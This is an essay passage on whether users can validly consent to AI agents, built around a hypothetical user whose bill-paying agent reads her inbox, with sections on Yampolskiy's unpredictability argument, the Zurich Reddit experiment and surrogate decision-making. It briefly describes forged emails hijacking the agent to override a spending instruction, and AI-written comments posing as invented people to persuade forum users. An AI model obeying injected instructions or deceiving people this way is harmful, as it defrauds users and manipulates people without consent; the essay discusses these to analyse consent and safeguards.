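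Better information may also fail to help if a system influences people in ways they can't resist. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that social robots trigger instincts so deep that even a well-informed user may be unable to make a meaningful choice. They cite an experiment in which a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, such a user might have enough understanding but too little freedom from control. Ana's agent is probably a mild case, since Berzuk and colleagues think robots with bodies affect people more than characters on a screen do, and there is little need to design bill-paying software to charm its users.

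### Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can consent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for more than a decade, reaches a much broader conclusion. In *DESPITE DOOMSDAY WARNINGS*, a 2023 magazine interview, he said that the companies releasing chatbots were "running an experiment on 8 billion people", and that he didn't think anyone had consented to it.

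His research gives a reason to think that nobody could have consented. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of such a system, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as intelligent as the system, but the system is assumed to be more intelligent. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast *The Great Simplification*, he adds that if nobody can predict what a system is capable of, nobody can verify that it is safe.

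The argument combines this with the research codes, which require subjects to understand the risks of an experiment before they can consent to it. Nobody understands the risks of an unpredictable AI system, including the people who built it. So nobody can consent to its release, and the company is experimenting on people without permission. An hour with the developers would not have given Ana the understanding she needed, because they lack it too. The philosopher Etye Steinberg has studied this kind of radical ignorance.

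Even if people can't predict a system's actions, its risks may not be unknown. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can be quite sure of losing, and a patient can't predict a surgeon's hand movements but can know how often the operation fails. To consent, people need to know roughly what could happen to them, which may be possible even when they can't predict each action. Yampolskiy (2022) would answer that people can't know the range of outcomes from a superintelligent system either, and that these could include human extinction. That may be right, but it doesn't follow for every system that companies sell. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later.

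He also accepts that developers can test narrow tools properly. His example on The Great Simplification is a flight-booking program, which a developer can check for obvious failures such as booking a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. The company can likewise test whether Ana's agent pays the same bill twice or exceeds a spending limit, and tell her the results. But the agent also reads whatever strangers send her, and nobody can list all the emails an attacker might write. His argument therefore has some force against an agent with access to her whole inbox, and much less against one that can only pay five companies she has chosen.

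Roman Yampolskiy complains on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that people who click "I agree" on ordinary software don't know what they are agreeing to either. He contrasts software with cars and drugs, whose makers must show that a product is safe before selling it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Releasing a product does not obviously meet that definition, because the company may only want to sell subscriptions. But researchers at the University of Zurich plainly experimented on the public with AI, and they didn't ask for consent.

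They chose Change My View, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. For about four months, from late 2024 to early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Some comments responded only to the post. Others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past. For a third group, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. The AI also posed as invented people, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to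 six times the rate of human ones.

A faculty ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 and warned that the study on the forum would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university later explained that such advice was not binding. The researchers went ahead without telling users, and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. According to the forum's moderators, they also began tailoring arguments to individuals without going back to the committee. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

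The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them after collecting the data. The moderators told the forum's members in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying the study was valuable and its risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

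The users had asked strangers to change their minds, but on Faden and Beauchamp's view this did not authorise what the researchers did, because the users lacked facts that many of them would surely have thought worth considering. They thought they were inviting arguments from people. They didn't know that the survivor who wrote to them did not exist, or that software had profiled them first.

The researchers' claim that they couldn't have asked for consent is harder to dismiss, because people who know they are in a study may behave differently. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold information when this is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief people where appropriate. Deceiving people with an invented rape survivor may well carry more than minimal risk.

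Researchers have also studied AI persuasion with participants' consent. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which every participant first agreed to a consent form warning that some information might be inaccurate. The researchers did not hide the AI, and they corrected any potentially false claims before participants left. These studies can't show exactly how people would react on a real forum, but they show that researchers can learn a good deal about AI persuasion without deceiving participants about whether they are talking to an AI.

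### Why research needs consent when a product may not

A marketing firm could run similar accounts to sell mattresses. It would break Reddit's rules and perhaps some consumer laws, but no research ethics board would have to approve its plans. In 2012, for example, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect their moods. The scientists who published the results in 2014 treated users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal's editor expressed concern but noted that the Common Rule had not applied to Facebook because it was a private company.

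There are reasons to be stricter about consent in research than for consumer products. Researchers ask people to take risks for the benefit of others, while customers usually buy a product for their own benefit and can stop using it if it disappoints them. Research also has a history of terrible abuse, and universities depend on the public's trust.

These reasons justify some difference in treatment, but they don't fit every product. A marketing firm's fake accounts target people who aren't its customers and who can't stop using something they don't know about. Ana is a customer, but the company may also learn from her mistakes and use her data to improve what it sells to others. Faden and Beauchamp's argument also applies to commerce, because Ana's understanding of an act doesn't depend on whether the other party hopes to publish a paper or make a profit. Anyone who accepts their argument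 must therefore hold products to the same standard or explain what else makes selling them permissible.

### The objection from ordinary medicine

Medicine has a similar problem. Dougherty notes that patients and research volunteers regularly fail to understand basic facts doctors have told them, as comprehension studies confirm. If valid consent requires this understanding, malpractice is widespread. And if no realistic reform would make patients understand, insisting on this standard would deny people valuable treatment and prevent valuable research.

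Defenders can reply that substantial understanding is a modest requirement. A patient who has forgotten the exact risk of infection may still know that infections happen and can be serious. This resolves many of the worrying cases, but not all. A volunteer who believes that doctors picked the best drug for her, when a computer assigned it at random, has misunderstood something most people would want to consider.

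In such cases, defenders of this view can distinguish moral from institutional consent. Faden and Beauchamp allow institutions to consider cost and fairness when they set their rules, so a hospital may let doctors proceed once they have explained an operation carefully and the patient has signed. A doctor who follows these rules has not committed malpractice, even if the patient never autonomously authorised the operation.

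I think this reply succeeds in rescuing medicine, but it comes at a price.

Something other than consent must then make the operation permissible, such as the doctor's duty to act for the patient's good and the patient's right to sue a careless doctor. An AI company could not easily give the same reply, because Ana's contract caps the damages she can recover and makes her responsible for what the agent does.

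Dougherty defends a narrower requirement of understanding. He holds that consent is invalid if a person gives it because she isn't in a good enough position to decide, even when the other party could have done nothing more to help. So a company that told Ana everything it knew might still lack her valid consent. As with disclosure, though, her ignorance doesn't count against her consent if she would have clicked anyway. Faden and Beauchamp are stricter. For them, her ignorance invalidates her consent if she would have wanted to weigh the danger, whatever she then decided.

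Ana surely would have wanted to weigh it before connecting her card. So on Faden and Beauchamp's view, her consent is void, and the company had no valid permission to run the agent on her inbox and card, even for the bills it paid correctly.

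## The view that consent can be valid with little understanding

Faden and Beauchamp's view implies, oddly, that the company had no valid permission even to pay Ana's electricity bill correctly. Several philosophers argue that people can consent to things they understand very little about, as long as whoever asks for their consent has treated them properly. They disagree about how little understanding is enough and what proper treatment involves.

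### What a person still has to grasp

Gopal Sreenivasan started much of the recent debate in 2003, when he argued against the rule that research volunteers must understand whatever researchers have to tell them. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that this rule confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard and makes researchers solely responsible for what volunteers understand. The rule would also force many good studies to stop, because patients often believe that a trial is meant to treat them when its purpose is to produce knowledge, a mistake bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception. He thinks researchers must take reasonable steps to explain a study, but volunteers need to understand only what it means to consent and roughly what will happen to them, such as having injections.

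His argument relies heavily on other protections. In *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, Bromwich (2014) reconstructs it as starting from the idea that one purpose of understanding a study is to let people protect their own interests. Suppose an independent committee has approved a trial, the drug has passed the first phase of testing, and the likely benefits to each volunteer outweigh the risks. Joining is then in a volunteer's medical interests even if she misunderstands the risks, so her mistake does not harm her.

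Bromwich replies that hardly any trials meet this standard. Researchers usually need extra scans, blood samples or biopsies to collect their data, and these add risk without helping the volunteer. The argument helps Ana's company even less, because no independent committee has found that the agent is likely to do her more good than harm.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill reach a similar conclusion by asking what consent is for. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), they describe it as a way of permitting particular acts, and deny that it is mainly a way of exercising autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes their view among those that treat consent as a safeguard against abuses such as assault, deceit and coercion. The difficulty it raises for this view is that a doctor who has explained an operation honestly and well, but finds that the patient has misunderstood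 a crucial risk, should explain it again, even though there is no abuse left to prevent.

It is less clear how much understanding Manson and O'Neill require of the patient. Dougherty reads them as requiring full understanding, but other writers have used the idea of consent as communication to require less. *Advance research directives*, for example, describes this idea as a way to separate the validity of consent from how much a patient understands.

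Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, also treat consent as communication, and they set the lowest standard that still looks workable. They require a person to understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. To meet the last requirement, she and the other party must agree on how her rights against that party will change. She doesn't have to understand the risks.

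Millum and Bromwich's hardest case concerns Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind used for drawing blood. The doctor uses a much larger one, which Vincent would have refused if he had seen it beforehand. Millum and Bromwich think what Vincent permitted depends on what he and the doctor each took "needle" to mean. If Vincent took it to mean any medical needle, he permitted the large one. If he took it to mean a blood-drawing needle while the doctor meant any medical needle, he permitted only the thin one. And if the doctor meant the large one specifically, they failed to communicate and Vincent permitted nothing.

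The same test applies to Ana's permission for the agent to make payments. If the company meant any payment but Ana thought it meant only her bills, she did not permit the unwanted subscription.

Millum and Bromwich defend their low standard with further cases about Miguel, a man with advanced lung cancer who agrees to an experimental injection. In one, his doctor tells him every known risk, but the injection has others that no scientist has discovered. His consent seems valid, since otherwise nobody could consent to an experimental drug. In another, the doctor knows about one of those other risks and keeps it from him. His consent now seems invalid, even though he understands exactly the same facts as before. The difference must therefore lie in what the doctor did, which was to take control of his decision by hiding the risk.

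This is a strong argument against requiring people to understand every risk that matters to them. It also supports the frank company's position, because a clear warning about forged emails would have been enough for Ana's consent even if she didn't understand it. *Online consent* likewise rejects the common view that people's agreement to online terms is flawed when they don't know what the terms say.

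But controlling people's decisions isn't the only way to fail them. Dougherty imagines a researcher who hands out no information sheets because she believes nobody reads them. She has plainly failed her volunteers, though she isn't trying to influence what they decide. A company might leave out a warning for the same reason.

### The duty to help someone decide

Dougherty's own principle covers the careless researcher. If one party has a duty to help a person decide, and she makes a choice because that party breaches the duty, it can't use her choice to justify what it does to her.

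He introduces the principle with a case adapted from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, which doesn't involve consent. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it elsewhere, and it injures a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site. Who is responsible depends on his choice to walk there, but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took care to limit the danger, and told people about it. The officials can't defend themselves by pointing to his choice if they put up no sign and he would have gone round had he seen one. But if there was a clear sign and he stopped reading after the word "Warning", he can't blame them for what he didn't know.

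The physician who didn't warn his prostate patient about sterility is in the same position as officials who put up no sign. The patient did sign, but the physician can't appeal to that choice, because his own failure to warn the patient produced it.

The duty doesn't cover dangers that nobody has discovered, and it requires only reasonable steps. Dougherty thinks people who tick a box without reading terms "of reasonable length" are responsible for their own ignorance. That helps a company that gives a short, clear warning, but not a company that puts the warning on page 40 of its terms.

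Some duties to disclose exist for other people's benefit, and breaking them doesn't invalidate consent. In one of Dougherty's examples, a politician illegally hides a donation, and a neighbour who would have objected to the donor invites him to dinner. The politician has wronged the public, but he isn't trespassing. Similarly, if a law required AI companies to publish their electricity use and Ana's company did not, her consent would still be valid, even if she would have boycotted the company had she known.

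So far Dougherty could agree with Millum and Bromwich that a person needs very little understanding once the other party has done its duty. He disagrees with them about a case in which a refugee is trapped in a half-collapsed shelter and shares no language with the medic trying to help him. Pulling him out carries a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic could wait for engineers to free him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will fall and kill him first. The medic could also prop up the building with a beam that would crush the refugee's foot. Using gestures, the medic can convey only an offer to move him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

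The medic has hidden nothing and has explained as much as anyone could. The refugee knows that he is agreeing and what he is agreeing to. He appears to meet Millum and Bromwich's conditions, but Dougherty doesn't think the refugee's thumbs-up is enough to justify moving him. Dougherty thinks the medic should do whatever is in the refugee's best interests, as if he were unconscious. His reason is that consent is supposed to let people deal with each other while protecting them from each other. If consent took effect however little a person knew about serious risks and alternatives, it would offer too little protection.

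A defender of the minimal view could answer that the thumbs-up does give permission, but that the medic must still choose well because he is caring for an injured man. Millum and Bromwich accept that doctors can owe patients help of this kind. The medic should act the same way on both accounts, so the dispute matters little in the shelter. It could matter a great deal with an AI company, because if a user's uncomprehending yes is valid and the company owes her no special care, the company can go ahead without violating any requirement of consent.

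A valid refusal requires less understanding than valid consent. Sreenivasan suggested that, in a trial that is good for volunteers, consent given in ignorance should count for as much as a refusal made in ignorance. Bromwich answers that a person who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but leaving her alone doesn't violate her rights, whereas performing the procedure without her valid consent would. So the company has to stop if Ana disconnects her agent, even if she does so because of a silly rumour.

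Dougherty thinks people can consent to a serious risk without understanding everything about it. A patient who has tried and failed to understand an operation's side effects can still accept them if she knows roughly how likely and how bad they are. This matters for AI because telling people how much they could lose is often much easier than explaining how they might lose it.

### Ignorance that nobody could remove

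People can't easily judge the size of a risk if the system may change substantially after they agree to it. Etye Steinberg discusses this problem in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). AI is gaining the ability to change how it works over time, so a person who accepts the terms today may not be able to know how the system will work next year. If valid consent has to be fully informed, nobody can validly consent to such a system.

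Steinberg points out that people face the same radical ignorance in other areas of life, yet seem able to give informed consent there. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain why ignorance undermines consent in some settings and not in others. Steinberg argues that imperfectly informed consent can be valid where institutions protect people's autonomy in the right way.

Daniel Villiger defended a related position in medical ethics in 2024. Some treatments change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand. A surrogate can't know how she will feel about giving up the baby, and psychedelic therapy may change what a patient cares about. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs concludes that patients can't give informed consent to this kind of change because they can't get the information they would need.

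Villiger replies that patients can understand that they are stepping into the unknown and still decide to do so. Doctors can't have a duty to disclose what nobody knows, though they should discuss the uncertainty openly. If doctors had to withhold every such treatment for lack of consent, the consent requirement would restrict the choices it is meant to protect. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, a published response to Villiger, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) summarise the conclusion as "irreducible ignorance does not necessarily invalidate a decision". *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* argues that patients could consent to psychedelic therapy even if consent did require adequate understanding.

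Asking people afterwards whether they regret a decision may not reveal whether they understood it. Most surrogates don't regret their decision, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that they understood it. Villiger is rightly cautious about that inference, because an experience that changes what people value may also change what they regret. For the same reason, a survey showing that AI users are content would be weak evidence that they understood what they agreed to, especially if they had come to depend on their agents.

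Taylor (2024) argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that someone who is ignorant or mistaken can choose autonomously and still fail to consent, because consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. If he is right, Ana could have freely chosen to take a chance without consenting to what followed.

Ana's case also differs from the surrogate's because AI companies control many of the changes that leave her uninformed, whereas nobody could tell the surrogate how she would feel. Ana's company decides when to replace the model her agent runs on. It can test the new model first, tell her what it found, and let her keep the old one for a while. Doctors can't have a duty to disclose what nobody can know, but a company that could have found out or waited doesn't have that excuse. The excuse applies better to a system that changes itself in ways its developer can't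 predict, although the developer still chose to sell it.

### Which protections AI users have

If Steinberg is right, the validity of Ana's consent depends partly on the protections around it. Medical research already protects volunteers who don't fully know what they are agreeing to. A committee reviews most studies before anyone joins, volunteers can leave whenever they like, and the consent form can't take away their right to sue a negligent researcher.

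Consumer AI has few equivalent protections. No ethics committee has to approve an agent before Ana connects her payment card, and most agents come without a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Outside experts might provide the missing assurance, but she can't yet count on them having done so. She keeps some right to sue, but the large companies' terms leave it worth little.

Ana is better off when it comes to leaving, since she can stop her payments in a minute by removing her card. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* calls meaningful opt-out from unregulated consumer apps "virtually non-existent". That is too pessimistic about her payments, but much closer to the truth for emails the company has already used to train a model. Being able to leave also protects her from later changes only if she hears about them.

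Even in medicine, AI can reach people without the usual protections. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) describes autonomous diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients use some of them directly on their phones, with no built-in disclosure mechanism. The paper also finds that the chain of accountability is broken. A clinic patient who doesn't understand a test can ask the doctor who ordered it, and can complain about that doctor if something goes wrong, but a patient using a phone alone may not even know that an autonomous system is making the diagnosis.

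These gaps don't rule out consent to software that nobody can see inside. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* argues that doctors can sometimes use such "black box" systems without violating informed consent, if patients know what part the AI plays in decisions about their care. But it allows doctors to tell patients less only where the patients' decisions remain voluntary, and it treats freedom as not being under someone else's domination. By that test, Ana is being asked to rely on the goodwill of a company that can change her agent and its terms as it pleases, and that owes her very little if things go wrong.

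### What Ana can judge without judging the software

One kind of protection is simple enough for Ana to assess by herself, even if she knows nothing about prompt injection. Suppose her bills come to $150 a month and her bank lets the agent spend no more than $200 in any thirty days. The company guarantees to refund, within a week, any payment she didn't ask for, whoever was at fault. Then the worst the agent can do with her card is leave her $200 short for a week, perhaps with a late fee if a thief uses up the limit before her bills are due.

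The limit helps even if the refund never comes. Say the agent costs $20 a month and saves her time she values at $100, so she gains $80 in a month when nothing goes wrong. On average, she comes out ahead as long as the monthly chance of the worst loss stays below a break-even point:

break-even chance = monthly gain ÷ worst loss

If the most she can lose is $200, the break-even chance is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. The agent would have to lose the full amount in two months out of five before it stopped being worth using, and she would surely cancel it long before then. Without the limit, a thief could take everything her card allows, say $8,000, and the break-even chance would fall to 1%.

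| What protects Ana | Her worst loss | Break-even chance per month |
|---|---|---|
| $200 limit and guaranteed refund | $200 for a week | None needed, as she gets the money back |
| $200 limit only | $200 | 40% |
| No limit or refund | $8,000 | 1% |
| Nothing, and the loss is her private email | Unknown | Impossible to calculate |

Ana can be confident that a commercial product doesn't fail completely in 40% of months. She can't tell whether its monthly risk is 0.5% or 2%, and without the limit her decision would depend on that difference. The 1% figure is also too high if losing $8,000 would ruin her, because it accounts only for the dollar amount of the loss.

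The limit must not depend on the agent following instructions. If Ana told it never to spend more than $200, a forged email that took control of it could override her instruction. A limit at the bank would hold whatever happened to the software, including changes nobody foresaw, so it would limit her financial losses under radical ignorance as well as ordinary ignorance. The caps in the companies' terms limit the companies' losses but not Ana's.

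Ana also knows how well protected she is, whereas Sreenivasan's volunteers could be safe without realising it, because a committee had weighed the risks for them. She can compare a possible loss of $200 with the evenings she would save and with paying her bills herself. That is close to what Dougherty asks for, even though Ana couldn't explain how the loss might occur.

Giving the agent access to her inbox is different, because if it sends a client's unpublished manuscript to a stranger, a refund can't undo that. The client might leave her or sue her, and the stranger might publish the manuscript or never open it. Ana could reduce the danger by letting the agent see only messages from the companies that bill her, but if it can read everything, she can't estimate even roughly how much she might lose.

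On Millum and Bromwich's view, Ana has validly permitted the agent to read her inbox and pay her bills, as long as the company didn't hide any risk it had reason to think she would care about. On Dougherty's view, she can validly consent to the payments if she has the limit and the refund, but her consent to payments without them, or to access to her whole inbox, is invalid if she agreed only because she didn't know how much she could lose.

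## The view that someone better placed can consent for the user

Ana can't estimate how much she could lose by giving the agent access to her whole inbox, but her sister, a security engineer, could make a decent attempt. If Ana let her sister decide, the company would get consent from someone who knows what prompt injection is. This would be proxy consent, which one person or program gives on behalf of another. Doctors routinely rely on it for patients who can't decide for themselves. Ana can decide for herself, so her sister could consent for her only if Ana authorized her to.

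### Two standards for deciding on someone's behalf

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient. If an unconscious man belongs to a faith that forbids blood transfusions, a surrogate using substituted judgment would refuse the blood, while one who considered only his survival and comfort would accept it.

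Substituted judgment usually takes priority, because it is meant to respect the patient's autonomy. The surrogate follows the patient's written instructions or, if there are none, relies on what the patient said and valued. The surrogate decides by best interests when nobody knows what the patient wanted, or when the patient has never been able to decide, as with small children. England and Wales use best interests for every adult who lacks capacity, but the decision-maker must take account of the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, according to Medical Protection's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The two standards can therefore lead to the same answer. Even a girl too young to compare two treatments may care a great deal about dancing, and a surrogate who knows this should count it in favour of the treatment that lets her dance.

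*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that following that decision is right. The moral claim is hardest to defend when people change. For example, a woman who prized her intellect may have written that nobody should prolong her life if she developed dementia, but now she has it and enjoys gardening and music. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes, because she has lost the capacity for autonomy. Agnieszka Jaworska would follow her present values as long as she still has some, even if she needs help acting on them. Software that stores Ana's preferences could also hold her to views she has dropped, but Ana can correct it.

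The American Medical Association tells physicians to turn first to the surrogate the patient named, then to family or close friends. Physicians should consult an ethics committee if the surrogate's choice clearly isn't what the patient would have wanted, couldn't reasonably be in the patient's interest, or mainly serves the surrogate or someone else. Utah's law allows a physician to act as the default surrogate. That physician may rely on an ethics committee's view of the patient's interests if nobody can find out the patient's wishes.

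### How often surrogates predict correctly

David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In these studies, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time, which is not very impressive given that random guesses on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

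Later results are similar on average but vary widely. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. Both extremes appear in one experiment with 14 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates who had only heard a description of advanced dementia were right 33% of the time, while those who had also watched a video of a patient were right 100% of the time. Some of the studies also contradict the 2006 review on whether talking helps. In one with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct guess were 89% higher if the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate.

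Even high agreement can mean little. A later study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found 96% agreement when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But nearly everyone wanted the drug, so surrogates who knew nothing about the patient would usually have been right. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

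kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so chance alone would produce about 95.1% agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. It fell to −0.02 for the decision whether to join an adaptive trial, whose design can change as results come in. The surrogates did worst on the least familiar choice, which suggests that proxies may also do badly when they have to guess what someone would think of a new kind of software.

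Surrogates also overestimate how well they know the other person's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over with those of their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather or very well, yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation. They may have guessed partly from their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

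*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites several studies in which doctors were worse than families at predicting what patients would want. This matters for AI because doctors understand the treatments far better than families do. Ana's sister may likewise know all about email attacks without knowing how Ana would weigh a lost client against a free evening.

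### Software that predicts what a patient would want

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on opinion surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same cases.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested three models trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. The most accurate one was right 70.6% of the time about whether a person wanted resuscitation, and all three did better than the participants' own partners. But 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey wanted resuscitation, so always guessing yes would have been right about 63% of the time in that sample. The models seem to have learned only a little about individuals.

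Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on a patient's own writing and records to predict the patient's preferences. They concede that nobody can confirm its predictions for a patient who can no longer answer, but point out that human surrogates have the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients.

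People seem open to the idea. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement with an AI agent that helped people plan their future care, though agreeing with a suggestion is easier than predicting a choice. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported software that predicts patients' preferences. But surrogates wanted to decide how to use it, and some feared it might help someone deny patients expensive care.

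Correctly predicting that someone would consent is not the same as having their consent. If Ana's neighbour takes her bicycle without asking, he takes it without her consent, even if she would happily have lent it to him. In *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?*, Broström and Johansson (2007) raise the title's question about substituted judgment. For an unconscious patient, a good guess may be the best that anyone can do. But a company can ask Ana, so it needs a reason to guess her answer instead.

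### Parents and chatbots

Parents have an obvious claim to decide for their children, and most care more about their child's interests than any company does. But a father who accepts a chatbot's terms for his ten-year-old daughter probably knows no more about the system than Ana knows about her agent, and he may know less than his daughter does about what she tells it.

US rules generally require researchers who study children to get a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's assent. Assent means actual agreement, so silence isn't enough. If a study offers the child no benefit, parents can ordinarily agree only to minimal risk or slightly more. This limit exists because parents are accepting a risk that their child will bear.

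American courts also sometimes limit what a parent can agree to on a child's behalf. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), a mother had signed a form for her twelve-year-old son, who broke his leg at a skateboard park. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that she could not waive his right to sue for negligence, but it enforced her agreement to arbitrate the dispute. So a parent who accepts a chatbot company's terms might commit a child's claim to arbitration without giving it up, at least in New Jersey.

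This also limits how far OpenAI can rely on its rule that users under 18 need a parent's permission. That permission lets a teenager use a chatbot, but no parent could consent on a child's behalf to the kind of harm the Raines allege.

The effects of a parent's permission can also outlast childhood. If a parent lets a company train a model on a nine-year-old's conversations, the child can't easily remove their influence on the model when she turns 18, although by then the decision should be hers.

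### Employers and hospitals

An employer is often much better placed than its staff to judge an AI system. It can demand test results, negotiate the contract and pay a security firm to attack the software before anyone uses it. But a system that times workers' breaks may serve the employer at their expense. If a medical surrogate's decision served the surrogate at the patient's expense, the American Medical Association would want an ethics committee to review it. Staff can't easily solve this problem by consenting themselves. European privacy regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so in most cases they expect employers to rely on a legal basis other than consent.

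Employers seem to make decisions about AI agents at work as employers, not as proxies for their employees. Suppose Ana works for a translation company that connects an AI agent to her work inbox. The company can permit the agent to read its own business records, but it can't waive Ana's complaint if the agent also reads a message to her doctor.

Hospitals look more like real proxies, because their doctors owe duties to each patient. A hospital can use its own past cases to test a program that predicts infections, which no patient could do. Hospitals also choose scanners and surgical tools without asking patients, and few people object. So patients may not need to consent to every program a hospital uses, provided somebody competent has checked it.

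That argument fails when the software does something a patient has a separate right to refuse. A proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025 accuses Sharp HealthCare of using an AI tool to record patients' visits without their permission. The complaint also alleges that medical notes contained false statements that patients had agreed. If so, anyone who checked the notes later would have found a record of consent that patients never gave.

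### How software can consent for its user

According to the IEEE Computer Society's summary, *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) describes software that would choose and communicate consent for its user. The paper suggests this might improve on take-it-or-leave-it notices, but it favors continuing consent, in which companies and users keep negotiating the terms.

Such software first needs a record of what its user wants. Ana could write rules, such as "never let anyone train a model on my clients' documents", or the program could infer them from her past choices. When a website asks for something, the program works out who wants which data, for what purpose and for how long, then compares the request with her rules. If the rules cover the request, the program answers and should log what it agreed to. If they don't, it can ask her, refuse, or guess.

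How readily it should guess depends on what mistakes cost. If the program accepts only when this costs less on average than refusing, it needs to be at least this sure that Ana would agree:

required confidence = cost of a wrong yes ÷ (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no)

If wrongly accepting is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the program should accept only when the probability that accepting is right is at least 95%. None of the medical predictors comes close to 95%.

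One serious attempt has already failed at the second step. In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a format that let sites describe their privacy policies in code, so that browsers could compare them with users' preferences. In *Token Attempt* (2010), Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues checked the short coded policies of 33,139 websites and found errors in about a third. Some sites had apparently copied a misleading code to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies. A modern agent could read the full policy instead, but it would still depend on the policy being true.

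Global Privacy Control avoids most of these difficulties because it only communicates one choice. When a user turns it on, her browser adds a short signal to every request, meaning "do not sell or share my data". California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including a claim that it had ignored such signals. From January 2027, browsers must offer California users a setting of this kind.

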